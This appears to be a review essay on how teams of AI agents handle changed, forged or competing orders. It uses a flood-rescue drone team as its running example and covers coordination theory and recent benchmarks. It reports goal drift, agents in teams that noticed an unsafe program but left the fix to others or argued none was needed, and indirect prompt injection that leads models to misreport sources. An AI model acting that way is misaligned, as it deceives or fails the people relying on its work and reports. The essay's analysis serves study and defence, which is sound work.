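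A good success rate can also hide work that is no longer needed. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) found that outdated instructions could make coding agents waste effort, including on checks that tested nothing, without lowering their success rate. The agents worked around the bad instruction within a few calls but never corrected the file, so the next agent would encounter the same instruction.

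Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on the IntentFlux, InterruptBench or AgentChangeBench tasks. The closest substitute is *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash on a different set of 181 web tasks. Each change to the instructions comes when the agent reaches a particular stage, such as seeing the first search results. Some changes are conditional, for example allowing overnight flights only if daytime ones cost over $150 more.

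The models responded appropriately right after 67 to 69 per cent of the changes, but fully completed only 28 to 43 per cent of the tasks. DeepSeek's model had the highest completion rate, but it was also the judge, which may have raised its score. Delivering the requirements during the task had mixed effects, so the low completion rates are probably largely due to the number of requirements, about seven per task. Rewriting the instruction without resetting the browser improved results, while resetting the browser made them worse. For drone A, the equivalent would be to replace the old orders with one current order but keep the map of streets it has already searched.

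### Gradual drift from a goal

An agent can also move away from its goal even when nobody has changed the goal, which researchers call goal drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this drift is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. Drone A, for example, might stop on its way to the school to check one house, then the next, and never reach the school.

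In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied how agents drift from their goals in a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, the agent's overall goal was to minimise emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profit first and switch back once the fund reached a certain size. Agents that had pursued profit for longer were worse at switching back. They usually drifted more through inaction, by failing to sell the polluting companies they already owned, than through action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 rounds, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

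To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour, and that distance from the original instruction mattered less. However, most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

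*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These held to a fixed goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds, despite messages urging them to abandon it. But several drifted when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had strayed from the goal. This effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, so it depends on the setting. A replacement drone could similarly pick up a mistake by reading its predecessor's log.

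In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 rounds but left the record of the agent's own actions in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Sonnet switched to the new one. So deleting a withdrawn order may not be enough if the agent's context still includes a record of following it. However, the researchers did not announce the change, whereas a commander normally would.

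Drift is also hard to define for a team that should use initiative. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that agents on long tasks must adapt their subgoals, and that testers have no agreed criterion for when adaptation becomes drift.

### From one user to a commander's team

A robot whose planner is a language model will have the same problem with old text, so restating the full order and checking what the agent does next should help there too. The scores themselves don't carry over. Nearly all these experiments have one agent serving one user, who is always genuine. (Forged instructions are a separate problem, as is spreading an order through a team, which testbeds such as Strategic World examine.)

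Mistakes do more harm when agents act in the physical world. The agents in *Experience Rot* that reached 99 per cent still wrote the outdated version first, then read it back and corrected it. This roughly doubled or tripled the number of model calls but did no other harm. A drone that first follows its old route into a newly closed corridor might not get the chance to correct itself. It also can't recover the battery charge it has used, and the rescue boats may already be heading to the wrong street.

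The web agents also received every message in full before their next action. Drone C, by contrast, receives nothing at minute 12, and A and B may have different records of what the commander said earlier. Even a perfect list of active requirements on drone A would not show that C was still working from the old list.

The benchmarks also largely lack time pressure. They count turns, actions or model calls, and a website usually stays the same while the agent chooses its next step. A flood keeps changing during that time, so a fix that adds another model call after every message might improve a drone's decision but delay it too long.

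Designers of a drone team have one advantage over designers of a general assistant, because a search mission has a fairly short list of possible goals and limits. They can store the current order outside the conversation, as the weights and limits of a planner, and let a separate program enforce the corridor. The language model would interpret each change once, when it arrives, instead of reconstructing the whole order before every action. However, any mistake in that interpretation would last until somebody corrected it.

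## How does a changed order reach the whole team?

Nearly all the agents in the experiments so far received the new instruction. In the flooded town, drone C does not receive it, so improving how A reads the order won't help C. The commander can keep calling C, but A or B may come within range of it first. They will then pass the order on only if their designers made that part of their job.

### What team members owe each other

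Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991) compares ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in both coordinate, but only the convoy drivers are doing something together, while those in traffic just follow signs and rules. If a convoy driver learns that the destination has closed, it would be odd for them to go home without telling the others, whereas in traffic nobody would expect to be told.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, turned this into a formal definition of joint commitment. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), sets out its parts. A team is jointly committed to a goal *p*, for a reason *q*, if its members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true, mutually know that they all want it, and mutually believe that each of them holds *p* as a "weak goal" until the whole team knows it is over. A member with a weak goal is in one of two positions. Either it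 still wants to bring *p* about, or it has privately found that *p* is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant and has committed itself to making this known to the others. (Mutual belief means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end.)

A change of intent can end a commitment by making *q* false. For the search team, *p* could be "we have searched the east bank" and *q* "the commander still wants it searched". If the commander says "Stop the search and find where the levee has broken", *q* becomes false. Drone A may then drop the search, but it must still tell C that the commander no longer wants it. "Prioritise the school" ends only the team's smaller commitment to search the streets in the old sequence.

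The theory also requires that a commitment begin with a request from one member and exist only once all the others have confirmed. Applied strictly, this rule would stop A and B from starting on the school until C replied, which could take all night.

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus derive much the same duty from the theory of shared plans. As Tambe summarises it, the theory relies on each member's own intentions rather than a joint state of mind. Some of those intentions concern what teammates or the group will do. Drone A can intend to search one wing of the school itself and also intend *that* the team search the school. In a full shared plan, the members agree on all the steps, and a person or subgroup has a plan for each one. The others need to believe that this person or subgroup can carry out the step, but they don't need to know how. Real teams mostly have partial plans, in which some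 steps are still undecided or unassigned.

Under this theory, A tells C about the school because A intends that the team search it, and the team can't do so properly if C doesn't know. This takes more reasoning than following the rule "announce that the old task is over", but it helps A work out what else C needs to hear, such as which streets the water has cut off. Neither theory accounts for the resources that communication uses.

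### STEAM and the cost of a message

Tambe came to these theories after repeated failures. In 1995 and 1996 he and his colleagues were building simulated helicopter pilots for military exercises. Each pilot was a separate program with hand-written rules for coordination. In one exercise the company's commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed. The researchers could fix each failure by adding another rule, but new failures kept appearing as the missions grew.

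Tambe's replacement, STEAM, gives every pilot the same general rules of teamwork. It marks some plans as team plans. A pilot normally can't begin a team plan until the leader has announced it and the others have confirmed, and can't end it on its own. If a pilot finds that the plan is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, STEAM gives it the task of telling the others. The message also includes any information the next task requires. For example, a pilot that sees tanks on the route tells the company to abandon the flight plan and evade, and adds the tanks' position and direction. STEAM also tracks who fills which role. If nobody has the scouting role, a subteam that can scout takes it over, or the company returns home if no subteam can.

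Announcing everything would swamp the radio, and near an enemy each transmission is a risk. STEAM therefore compares two options. Let *B* be the value of ending a plan together, *C*c the cost of a message, τ the probability that the teammates don't already know, and *C*mt the loss if they carry on without knowing. Sending is worth *B* − *C*c and silence is worth *B* − τ*C*mt, so a pilot should send when

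τ × *C*mt > *C*c

In clear weather, the pilots don't announce that they have passed a waypoint, because everyone can see it and the team loses little if someone misses it. They do announce an enemy tank, even though the others have probably seen it too, because the team would lose much more if someone had missed it.

Suppose drone A loses 2 points for each message it sends, and the team loses 10 if a teammate stays on the old objective. Drone B was in range and has a 0.9 chance of having heard the commander, so the expected loss from not messaging B is 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. This is less than the 2 points A would lose by sending the message, so A shouldn't send it. Drone C certainly hasn't heard, so the expected loss is 10 points and A should message C. If the order had closed a new corridor and the team would lose 90 points when a teammate missed it, the expected loss for B would be 9 points,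 and A should message B as well.

The rule assumes that every message a pilot sends arrives. If a message arrives only with probability *r*, the left side becomes *r* × τ × *C*mt. With C behind a hill and *r* at 0.1, calling from where A is now would be worth only 1 point, less than the penalty for sending the message. A would do better to climb first or ask another agent that has a clear line to C.

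Tambe extended the rule to cases where the pilot isn't sure the plan has ended. If δ is the probability that it has, and *C*n is the nuisance of calling off a good plan, the pilot should announce the end only when

δ × τ × *C*mt > *C*c + (1 − δ) × *C*n

With a low δ, STEAM can send a milder warning that the plan is under threat. This suits an agent that has inferred a change of intent from the commander's camera views. At a probability of 0.65, drone A can reasonably tell its teammates that the commander may now want the school, but not to stop searching the streets.

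To test the rule, Tambe compared three versions of the attack team. The "balanced" pilots followed the rule, the "cautious" pilots always communicated, and the "reckless" pilots communicated only when the penalty for silence was high. The balanced and cautious teams both completed the mission under all six sets of conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, or more. The computer could not run the cautious team in real time when it had more than six pilots. The balanced team sent more messages when visibility was poor and fewer when messages became expensive. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because its pilots failed to send one necessary message.

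In a second kind of mission, escorting transport helicopters, the reckless team did well with only one or two messages. It went wrong when Tambe had the transports arrive late at the rendezvous. Sending few messages can work as long as events follow the plan, but it is a poor habit for a team whose orders may change.

STEAM's estimates were crude because it rated each quantity as low, medium or high and relied on people to supply the penalties. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) measured the effect of this crudeness in a smaller problem with two helicopters. An escort destroys an enemy radar at an unknown point on the route. The transport flies low and slowly to avoid detection until the escort tells it that the radar is gone or it sees this for itself. Pynadath and Tambe varied the penalty for sending a message and the chance that the transport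 would see for itself, each from 0 to 1. They then calculated how much reward each communication rule lost compared with the best decision the escort could make at the moment it destroyed the radar.

| Escort's rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low penalty for miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium penalty | 0.083 | 0.587 |

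STEAM did clearly better than either fixed policy, but it tended to send too many messages when the penalty for each was high and the transport was unlikely to see the radar destroyed. Its fixed estimates ignored how far the transport still had to fly, though news that arrives near the end of the journey saves little time. In some conditions the best policy left the transport uninformed, so establishing the mutual belief that joint commitment requires was not always worth the penalty for communicating.

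Pynadath and Tambe also searched every possible policy for the best one. When the transport had a good chance of seeing for itself, the best policy was for the escort to wait one step and send a message only if the transport hadn't sped up. Drone A could similarly watch whether B turns towards the school before repeating the order. The search took more than 150 minutes even for this tiny problem, so a drone could not run it in flight. The simpler calculation took less than five seconds.

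### Why a team can never be certain

Even a team that sends as many messages as it likes can't reach mutual belief over an unreliable link. Computer scientists call this the coordinated-attack problem, which *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) traces to Jim Gray's 1978 work.

Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may not get through. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the messenger arrives, but A doesn't know this, so he won't attack yet. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, which also arrives, but B doesn't know that it did. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, he is in doubt again. The generals can't attack even if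 every message arrives, because whoever sent the last one can't be sure that it did.

No cleverer exchange would help, as a short proof shows. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of delivered messages, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The plan guarantees that nobody attacks alone, so the other general must attack even if that message never comes. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. The number cannot be zero either, because then B would never have heard of the attack.

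Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on through every level. Each delivered message adds at most one level, so no finite number of messages adds them all. They prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, and that a group can't gain common knowledge by communicating if delivery isn't guaranteed. Joint commitment requires mutual belief, which has the same endless structure, so a team can't establish joint commitment, taken literally, over a radio that may lose messages. Tambe was aware of this problem. He had STEAM's leader repeat a message when it hears no reply in time, and left the general problem for future work.

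For a rescue team the result is less damaging than it sounds. The generals need certainty because acting alone is a disaster, while if A and B leave for the school without C, the team loses some of C's time. And where a mistake would be a disaster, one side's knowledge is often enough. Suppose the commander wants to open a second helicopter corridor. The pilot can wait until every drone has confirmed that it is out of the corridor and will stay out. The drones don't need to know that their confirmations arrived, because staying out does no harm if no helicopter comes. A lost confirmation causes delay but not a collision. (If C never answers, the pilot needs another way in.)

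Halpern and Moses also describe weaker kinds of group knowledge that real systems can often attain, such as agreement that everyone reaches eventually or within a fixed time. In practice, designers can repeat the message until the chance that someone has missed it is small enough. Suppose drone A has to pass an order to B, C and the ground robot, and each copy has a 20 per cent chance of getting lost. After *n* sendings, the probability that all three have it is

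(1 − 0.2ⁿ)³

Suppose each recipient acknowledges every copy that arrives, and acknowledgements get lost as often as orders do. Each time A sends the order, the probability that it hears back from a given recipient is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. After n sendings, the probability that A has heard from all three is (1 − 0.36ⁿ)³.

| Sendings | All three have the order | A has heard from all three |
|---|---|---|
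| 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

After two sendings, the whole team has the order 88 per cent of the time, but A can confirm this only 66 per cent of the time. If A waited for every acknowledgement before flying to the school, it would often be waiting when the whole team already had the order. It makes more sense to use missing acknowledgements to decide whom to call again, and to put a time in the order, such as "School first from minute 15." This leaves time for three sendings, after which the agents change over together 98 times in 100.

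A larger team needs only slightly more repetition. With ten recipients, three copies of the order reach everyone with probability 0.92, and four with probability 0.98. The calculation's main weakness is that it treats each loss as independent. A drone behind a hill will miss the second and third copies for the same reason it missed the first, so three copies sent within ten seconds may do no better than one. Copies sent minutes apart, or by different agents from different places, give results closer to the probabilities in the table.

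### From receiving an order to acting on it

Delivering a changed order is only the first step. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) presents a testbed called Strategic World that records the later steps separately. In the paper's example, two agents are repairing a water network when an authorised order tells the team to deliver bottled water instead. The first agent replies "Understood" but carries on with the repair. The second has lost contact and also carries on. An observer would see both agents doing the same obsolete work, but only the second still needs the message.

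Strategic World separates adoption from four other events: receipt, acknowledgement, relay and work. Receipt means the notice has become available to the agent, and acknowledgement records that the agent has recognised it. An agent relays a notice by submitting a copy for a teammate. Work moves a task forward, whether or not anyone still wants it done. None of these events follows automatically from another, and a change in the team's official objective doesn't alter any agent's own plan.

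In the main experiments, each of three agents has three tasks: a repair that takes eight units of work, a delivery that takes two, and a smaller duty that applies under any objective. An agent can do one thing per time step, so every message takes the place of a unit of work. Kim and colleagues disturbed the team in six ways, each with six combinations of message delay and starting time, for 36 cases in total. They compared two scripted protocols with a deadline of 18 steps.

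| Disturbance | What happens | Structured protocol | Efficient protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The objective changes from repair to delivery, and only one agent gets the notice | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Retained constraint | The objective changes, but earlier duties and a ban on a shortcut still hold | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Condition | The usual route closes and the objective stays the same | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
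| False authority | An unauthorised notice calls for a new objective | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Membership | One agent joins and another leaves while notices are still on their way | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Partition | One agent loses contact during the change and later reconnects | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Total | | 24 of 36 | 35 of 36 |

Under the structured protocol, every agent that receives a genuine notice acknowledges it, adopts it and relays it to its teammates before doing any work. As a result, agents waste steps sending one another copies of a notice they already have. Under the efficient protocol, the first agent to receive the notice relays it to everybody before doing anything else, then adopts it. The others don't relay it unless they have evidence that the first agent has left. Acknowledgement is optional and comes after work.

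Most of the structured protocol's failures happened because it ran out of time. With a deadline of 36 steps, it completed 34 of the 36 cases, and the efficient protocol completed all of them. Both remaining failures were in the membership group, where the only agent that knows about the change can leave before telling anyone. Having that agent relay the change first guards against this.

Removing either adoption or relaying from the efficient protocol cut its score to 12 of 36, even with the longer deadline. The result for adoption is largely due to the scripts, which make agents choose tasks by looking up the objective they have adopted. A real agent might start on the new task without updating that record.

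Similar cuts to the structured protocol show that teams can get the same overall score but fail for different reasons. In one version, agents acknowledged notices but neither adopted nor relayed them. In another, agents adopted notices but didn't relay them. Both versions completed only the 12 cases in which the real objective never changed. But in the first, agents did obsolete work 89 times after receiving the notice, while in the second, agents that had never received it did obsolete work 375 times. A better procedure for relaying notices could fix the second version but not the first, because its agents ignored the notices they received.

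### What the language-model runs add

Kim and colleagues also used a language model to control all three agents. They chose a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters, which is tiny next to the best current models. The model failed all three runs of the basic task, in which nothing changed. It finished 15 of the 18 required tasks and made 78 attempts at work that was already complete or belonged to another agent. The model also failed all three runs in which the objective changed. One agent in each run received the notice, but none of these agents adopted the new objective.

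We can learn very little from these failures about changing orders, because the model couldn't do the job even when the order stayed the same. The three runs of each kind were also identical, action for action, so each set counts as only one run. In a smaller but more informative check, the model acknowledged, adopted or relayed a notice correctly every time it was told to do just one of these. But when asked to do all three in sequence, it acknowledged the notice three times, so a commander would have heard three confirmations with no change in what the agent did.

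For a second experiment, the researchers used software to list the model's remaining tasks and remove clearly useless choices, such as work on finished tasks. With this help, three agents run by the model could complete the task when the objective stayed constant. In a trial run where the objective changed, the model's agent started its own deliveries before it had told both teammates about the new order. The researchers therefore added a rule that it must finish sending notices before doing other work.

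They tested the rule in four new settings, with the model running one agent and fixed scripts running the other two.

| Help given to the model | Settings completed | Notices received, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic help only | 1 of 4 | 9 |
| Plus a general reminder to coordinate | 0 of 4 | 11 |
| Plus advice about routes | 0 of 4 | 11 |
| Plus the rule to finish notices first | 4 of 4 | 12 |

In one setting, the agent without the rule sent its first notice one step earlier than the agent with the rule. But it did not get the order to the second teammate by the deadline, and its team left a task unfinished. The timing of the first notice is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent spreads an order. A designer would want a list of the teammates who have not yet received the order.

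Four settings with one small model are too few to establish how often the rule would help elsewhere. The team finished in time when the software forced the model to send its notices first and scripted teammates reliably did their part, but this doesn't show that the model had learned to coordinate. Strategic World also makes messages more dependable than a radio does, because once it accepts a notice it keeps it until the recipient is in contact, even if the sender has gone. With 20 per cent of messages lost, an agent told to "finish notices first" would have to repeat them until the recipients replied, and it could wait a long time for drone C. It would need to limit its attempts, then start on the new objective and try C again later.

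STEAM's formula would usually favor sending a message here too, although its pilots didn't share most information. The difference is mainly that more is at stake with a new objective, which scores high on both τ and *C*mt when teammates haven't heard about it. The efficient protocol also saves messages where it can by not repeating what others have already sent.

### When everyone has the order and nobody checks the result

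A team can also fail when every member has adopted its part of an order but nobody checks whether the parts add up to what the commander wanted. One cause is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people who would act if alone leave the matter to others when in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in language-model agents.

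In their main task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to lower the cost. In some runs one agent did all the work. In others a manager divided it among eight programmers, who all used the same model and couldn't message one another.

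The teams' programs were usually less safe than the single agents' programs. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good result from one agent, or from a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence of how well a team will do.

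To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams using Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the problem but said somebody else should deal with it, or argued that it didn't need fixing. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task. On the news task the figure was only 16 per cent and could have been due to chance, so most of the advantage there had some other cause. Even on the sepsis task the link may not be causal, because the researchers observed the behaviours and didn't assign them.

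They then tried several remedies. The table shows each remedy's estimated gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points across all five models, and includes the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

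The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change anyone's code. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and it stated what the finished system had to achieve. Using both was the most reliable remedy. The lead helped mainly by making sure somebody tested the program and fixed it. The document had little effect on who tested what, but it probably made each programmer more careful with their own part.

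Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, though many commanders would try something like this first.

The study used only one company's models, and it did not test a changed order because the objective stayed the same throughout each run. Still, a changed order could cause the same problem. When "Prioritise the school" arrives, A may take the east wing, B the west wing, and the ground robot the entrance. Each can do its part perfectly while nobody notices that C is still in the streets, or that B's new route crosses the helicopter corridor. The equivalent of the safety document is the full restated order, including the corridor limit, sent to every agent. The equivalent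 of the lead is one agent assigned to check every teammate's current objective and route after a change, with the authority to correct them.

If drone A has that job and its battery runs out, the team has the same problem as the Strategic World agents whose only informed member had left. So A should keep B updated on who has adopted the order, and B needs a rule for when to take over.

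## Whose orders should the team follow?

At minute 15, while the team is on its way to the school, a voice on the radio says, "Leave the school and go to the hospital." Before any agent adopts this order or passes it on, the team needs to know who sent it, whether that person may change the objective, and whether the order replaces "Prioritise the school" or adds to it. The team must answer each question separately, because a genuine message can still come from someone with no authority over the drones.

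### A forgery, a police officer and a second commander

A stranger with a radio could have sent the message and claimed to be the commander. A digital signature can expose this. The commander's handset uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text of each order. Every drone holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. If drone A relays a signed order to C, C can check that the commander wrote it and that A didn't garble it. Orders also need serial numbers so that drones can reject a recording of "Prioritise the school" that somebody rebroadcasts after the commander has withdrawn it. These checks can't detect a stranger who is using the commander's own handset.

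Even if a signature proves that a message came from a real police officer, the officer can't redirect the drones, because nobody gave the police command of them. The software therefore needs a list of who may change what. For example, the commander may change the objective and the helicopter controller may open or close a corridor, but the police officer may do neither. *Strategic World* records origin and permission separately, but Kim and colleagues used forged notices that lacked both, so their tests can't show whether an agent would refuse an order from a genuine officer who lacks permission.

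Although the drone turns down the officer's order, it should still pass the message to the commander as a report, because the officer may have seen people on the hospital roof. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions. A submissive drone would have flown to the hospital on the officer's order.

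In the third case, the first commander has validly prioritised the school, and the regional coordinator then gives another valid order. The coordinator takes over at minute 20 and at minute 22 says, "Search the clinic." Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of equal rank if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. If that is unclear, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. By this rule, the school stays on the list, the clinic is added, and the helicopter corridor remains closed. The rule doesn't settle which building to search first, so the drone should ask.

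Unlike a chat program, a radio network may deliver messages out of order. If the first commander gave an order at minute 19 and it reached drone C at minute 24, C would mistake it for the latest order. Agents should therefore sort orders by when the commander issued them. A drone that missed the handover will refuse the coordinator's genuine orders. To prevent this, the coordinator could attach to each new order a handover notice signed by the first commander or by someone above them both.

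### How language-model agents rank instructions

Developers train language models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules first, followed by its system messages, the application's developer, the user, and default guidelines. Quoted text and text returned by a tool, such as a web page or search result, have no authority by default, so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them. If the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask before doing anything that could have serious consequences.

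Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a similar approach. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions count, which are Anthropic, the business that deploys the model, and the user. An instruction inside a document or an email is information for the model to consider. Likewise, if one copy of Claude directs several others, its messages to them count as instructions, but their replies do not.

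This is a problem for a team that relays orders. To drone C, "The commander wants the school first" is quoted text from a teammate, and a model that strictly followed either company's ranking would not obey it. The operator can prevent this with a standing instruction, such as "Treat any order with the commander's signature as the commander's, whoever passes it on." The software should check the signature, because a language model can't verify one by reading it.

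Anthropic also lets Claude be less wary of an unverified message that asks it to be more cautious. A drone could likewise obey "Keep away from the hospital, there's a gas leak" without verifying it, because flying around the hospital would barely hinder the mission. But "Stop searching" also sounds cautious, and obeying a false version could leave people in the water. The exception is therefore safe only for limits that barely hinder the mission.

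### When text poses as an order

A language model receives both orders and information as text, so it can mistake one for the other. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) explains that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on the context. One message can also contain both. When untrusted material leads a model to follow instructions that its user never gave, security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

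Discarding such text would be a mistake in a flood. If drone A films a roof with "SEND A BOAT" painted on it, the words are an instruction from someone with no authority over the team, but they are also excellent evidence that someone on that roof needs a boat. The drone should report them, and the commander can decide where the boats go.

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for a security company, tested how well 32 model configurations keep to the ranking, using 2,323 tasks with conflicting instructions. When a user's request conflicted with a system rule, the models followed the rule 84.6 per cent of the time on average. When text from a tool conflicted with the user's task, they resisted the text only 69.6 per cent of the time. They scored 97 and 98 per cent on tasks without conflicts, so the conflict caused most of the failures.

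Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction from a tool, while an older Qwen model resisted 5 per cent. A detailed warning about untrusted text raised the average from 63 to 76 per cent but did not help the Qwen model. Opus's perfect score doesn't prove it is immune, because the test inserted instructions from fixed templates and a determined attacker would adapt.

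The type of failure may matter more to a commander than the rate. Models resisted unauthorised actions 78 per cent of the time, but resisted instructions to misreport what a source contained only 45 per cent of the time. A drone with the same weakness might stay on course but send back a false report, and the commander would then redirect the whole team with genuine orders based on it.

More ranks make the problem harder. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each instruction a numbered rank, with up to 12 ranks in a task. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 per cent of tasks, though missing one instruction out of a dozen was enough to fail a task. Coding tasks with the same number of instructions to satisfy give a fairer measure. Scores on these fell by 7 to 24 percentage points between tasks with six ranks and no conflicts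 and tasks with 12 ranks and up to 11 conflicts. Changing the rank numbers slightly while keeping their order changed whether some models passed in up to 17 per cent of cases, though ordinary variation between runs may explain part of this.

Both benchmarks used models that newer ones have since replaced, but there is still little reason to have a language model compare ranks. An ordinary program can check an order's signature, look up the sender's authority and discard an invalid order before the model reads it. The team still needs the model to judge whether two valid orders conflict, because that depends on what the orders mean.

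### When command moves

Armies change who commands whom during an operation, and the Army's written orders allow for this. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes software that could adjust to these changes. Each commander of a battalion, company or platoon had an "execution assistant", a program that compared incoming position reports with the plan and warned of trouble, such as a unit running late or two friendly units endangering each other.

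An assistant mainly watched the units directly under its owner, so it needed an accurate record of the hierarchy. Wilkins and colleagues represented a reorganisation as a mission in the plan, alongside missions like "move to the bridge". When the plan reached that mission, the assistant updated its hierarchy. If a platoon moved from one company to another, the second company's assistant would start giving warnings about that platoon. Wilkins and colleagues said the command software of the time couldn't handle such changes.

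Military experts judged fewer than 10 per cent of the assistants' alerts to be unwanted, but that result doesn't show whether every assistant learned of a reorganisation. If one missed it, both companies might believe they had the platoon, or neither might. A reorganisation in a shared plan is also easier to handle than an unplanned change of command, such as when Corporal York took over in the Argonne. The assistants could hold missions that took effect only under stated conditions, so a designer could write a succession into the plan the same way, for example "if the commander is silent for ten minutes, the deputy takes over." The danger is that a hill may have cut the commander off from only half the team, while the other half is still receiving orders.

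No protocol can rule this out over an unreliable radio, for the same reason that the two generals can't be certain of attacking together, but designers can choose which mistake to risk. During a handover, the drones in the flooded town could respect new limits from either commander but take a new objective only from the one with the later handover notice. They would sometimes avoid a street unnecessarily, but two commanders couldn't split the team by giving it conflicting objectives.

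Coalitions divide authority more permanently. Countries that lend forces to a NATO operation often attach "caveats", restrictions on how the coalition's commander may use them. If drone B belonged to a neighbouring country that banned filming inside buildings, "Search the school" would be a valid order that B couldn't fully carry out. The planner should store limits for each agent as well as for the team, so it can send B round the outside and A through the windows. The partners may also interpret the same order differently. An Australian team, following its doctrine, might treat the commander's method as part of the intent, while an American team would feel free to change it.

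### Serving several people at once

One approach to competing wishes is to add them up. *Harness-MU* (2026) models an agent that serves several users of different rank and tries to maximise their satisfaction, weighted by authority. In simplified form,

total = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + …

where each *a* is a person's authority and each *U* is how well the plan serves them. Suppose the commander has a weight of 3, and liaison officers from the police and the ambulance service have 2 each. Going to the school is worth 10 to the commander and 2 to each officer, so it scores 30 + 4 + 4 = 38. Going to the hospital is worth 2 to the commander and 10 to each officer, so it scores 6 + 20 + 20 = 46, and the two officers outvote the commander. That may be reasonable for colleagues choosing a meeting time, but it isn't command. Under strict ranking, the officers' wishes would count only where the commander had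 no preference.

But the team needs some rule. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that without one, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that whose interests come first is partly a question of governance, so engineers can't answer it alone.

People outside the chain of command also matter. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly studied agents that talk only to the user they serve and neglected agents that must stay loyal to one person while dealing with others. Anthropic distinguishes between people whose instructions count and people whose interests count. For example, a resident shouting at drone A from a window has no authority to give it orders, but the mission is meant to benefit that resident.

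### One agent each, or one for everybody?

The fire, police and ambulance services might each bring their own agents to the flood and compete for the same boats. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied office versions of this problem. In 77 scenarios, several users wanted more of a shared resource than was available. Either one agent served them all, or each user had their own agent and the agents could send messages. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.

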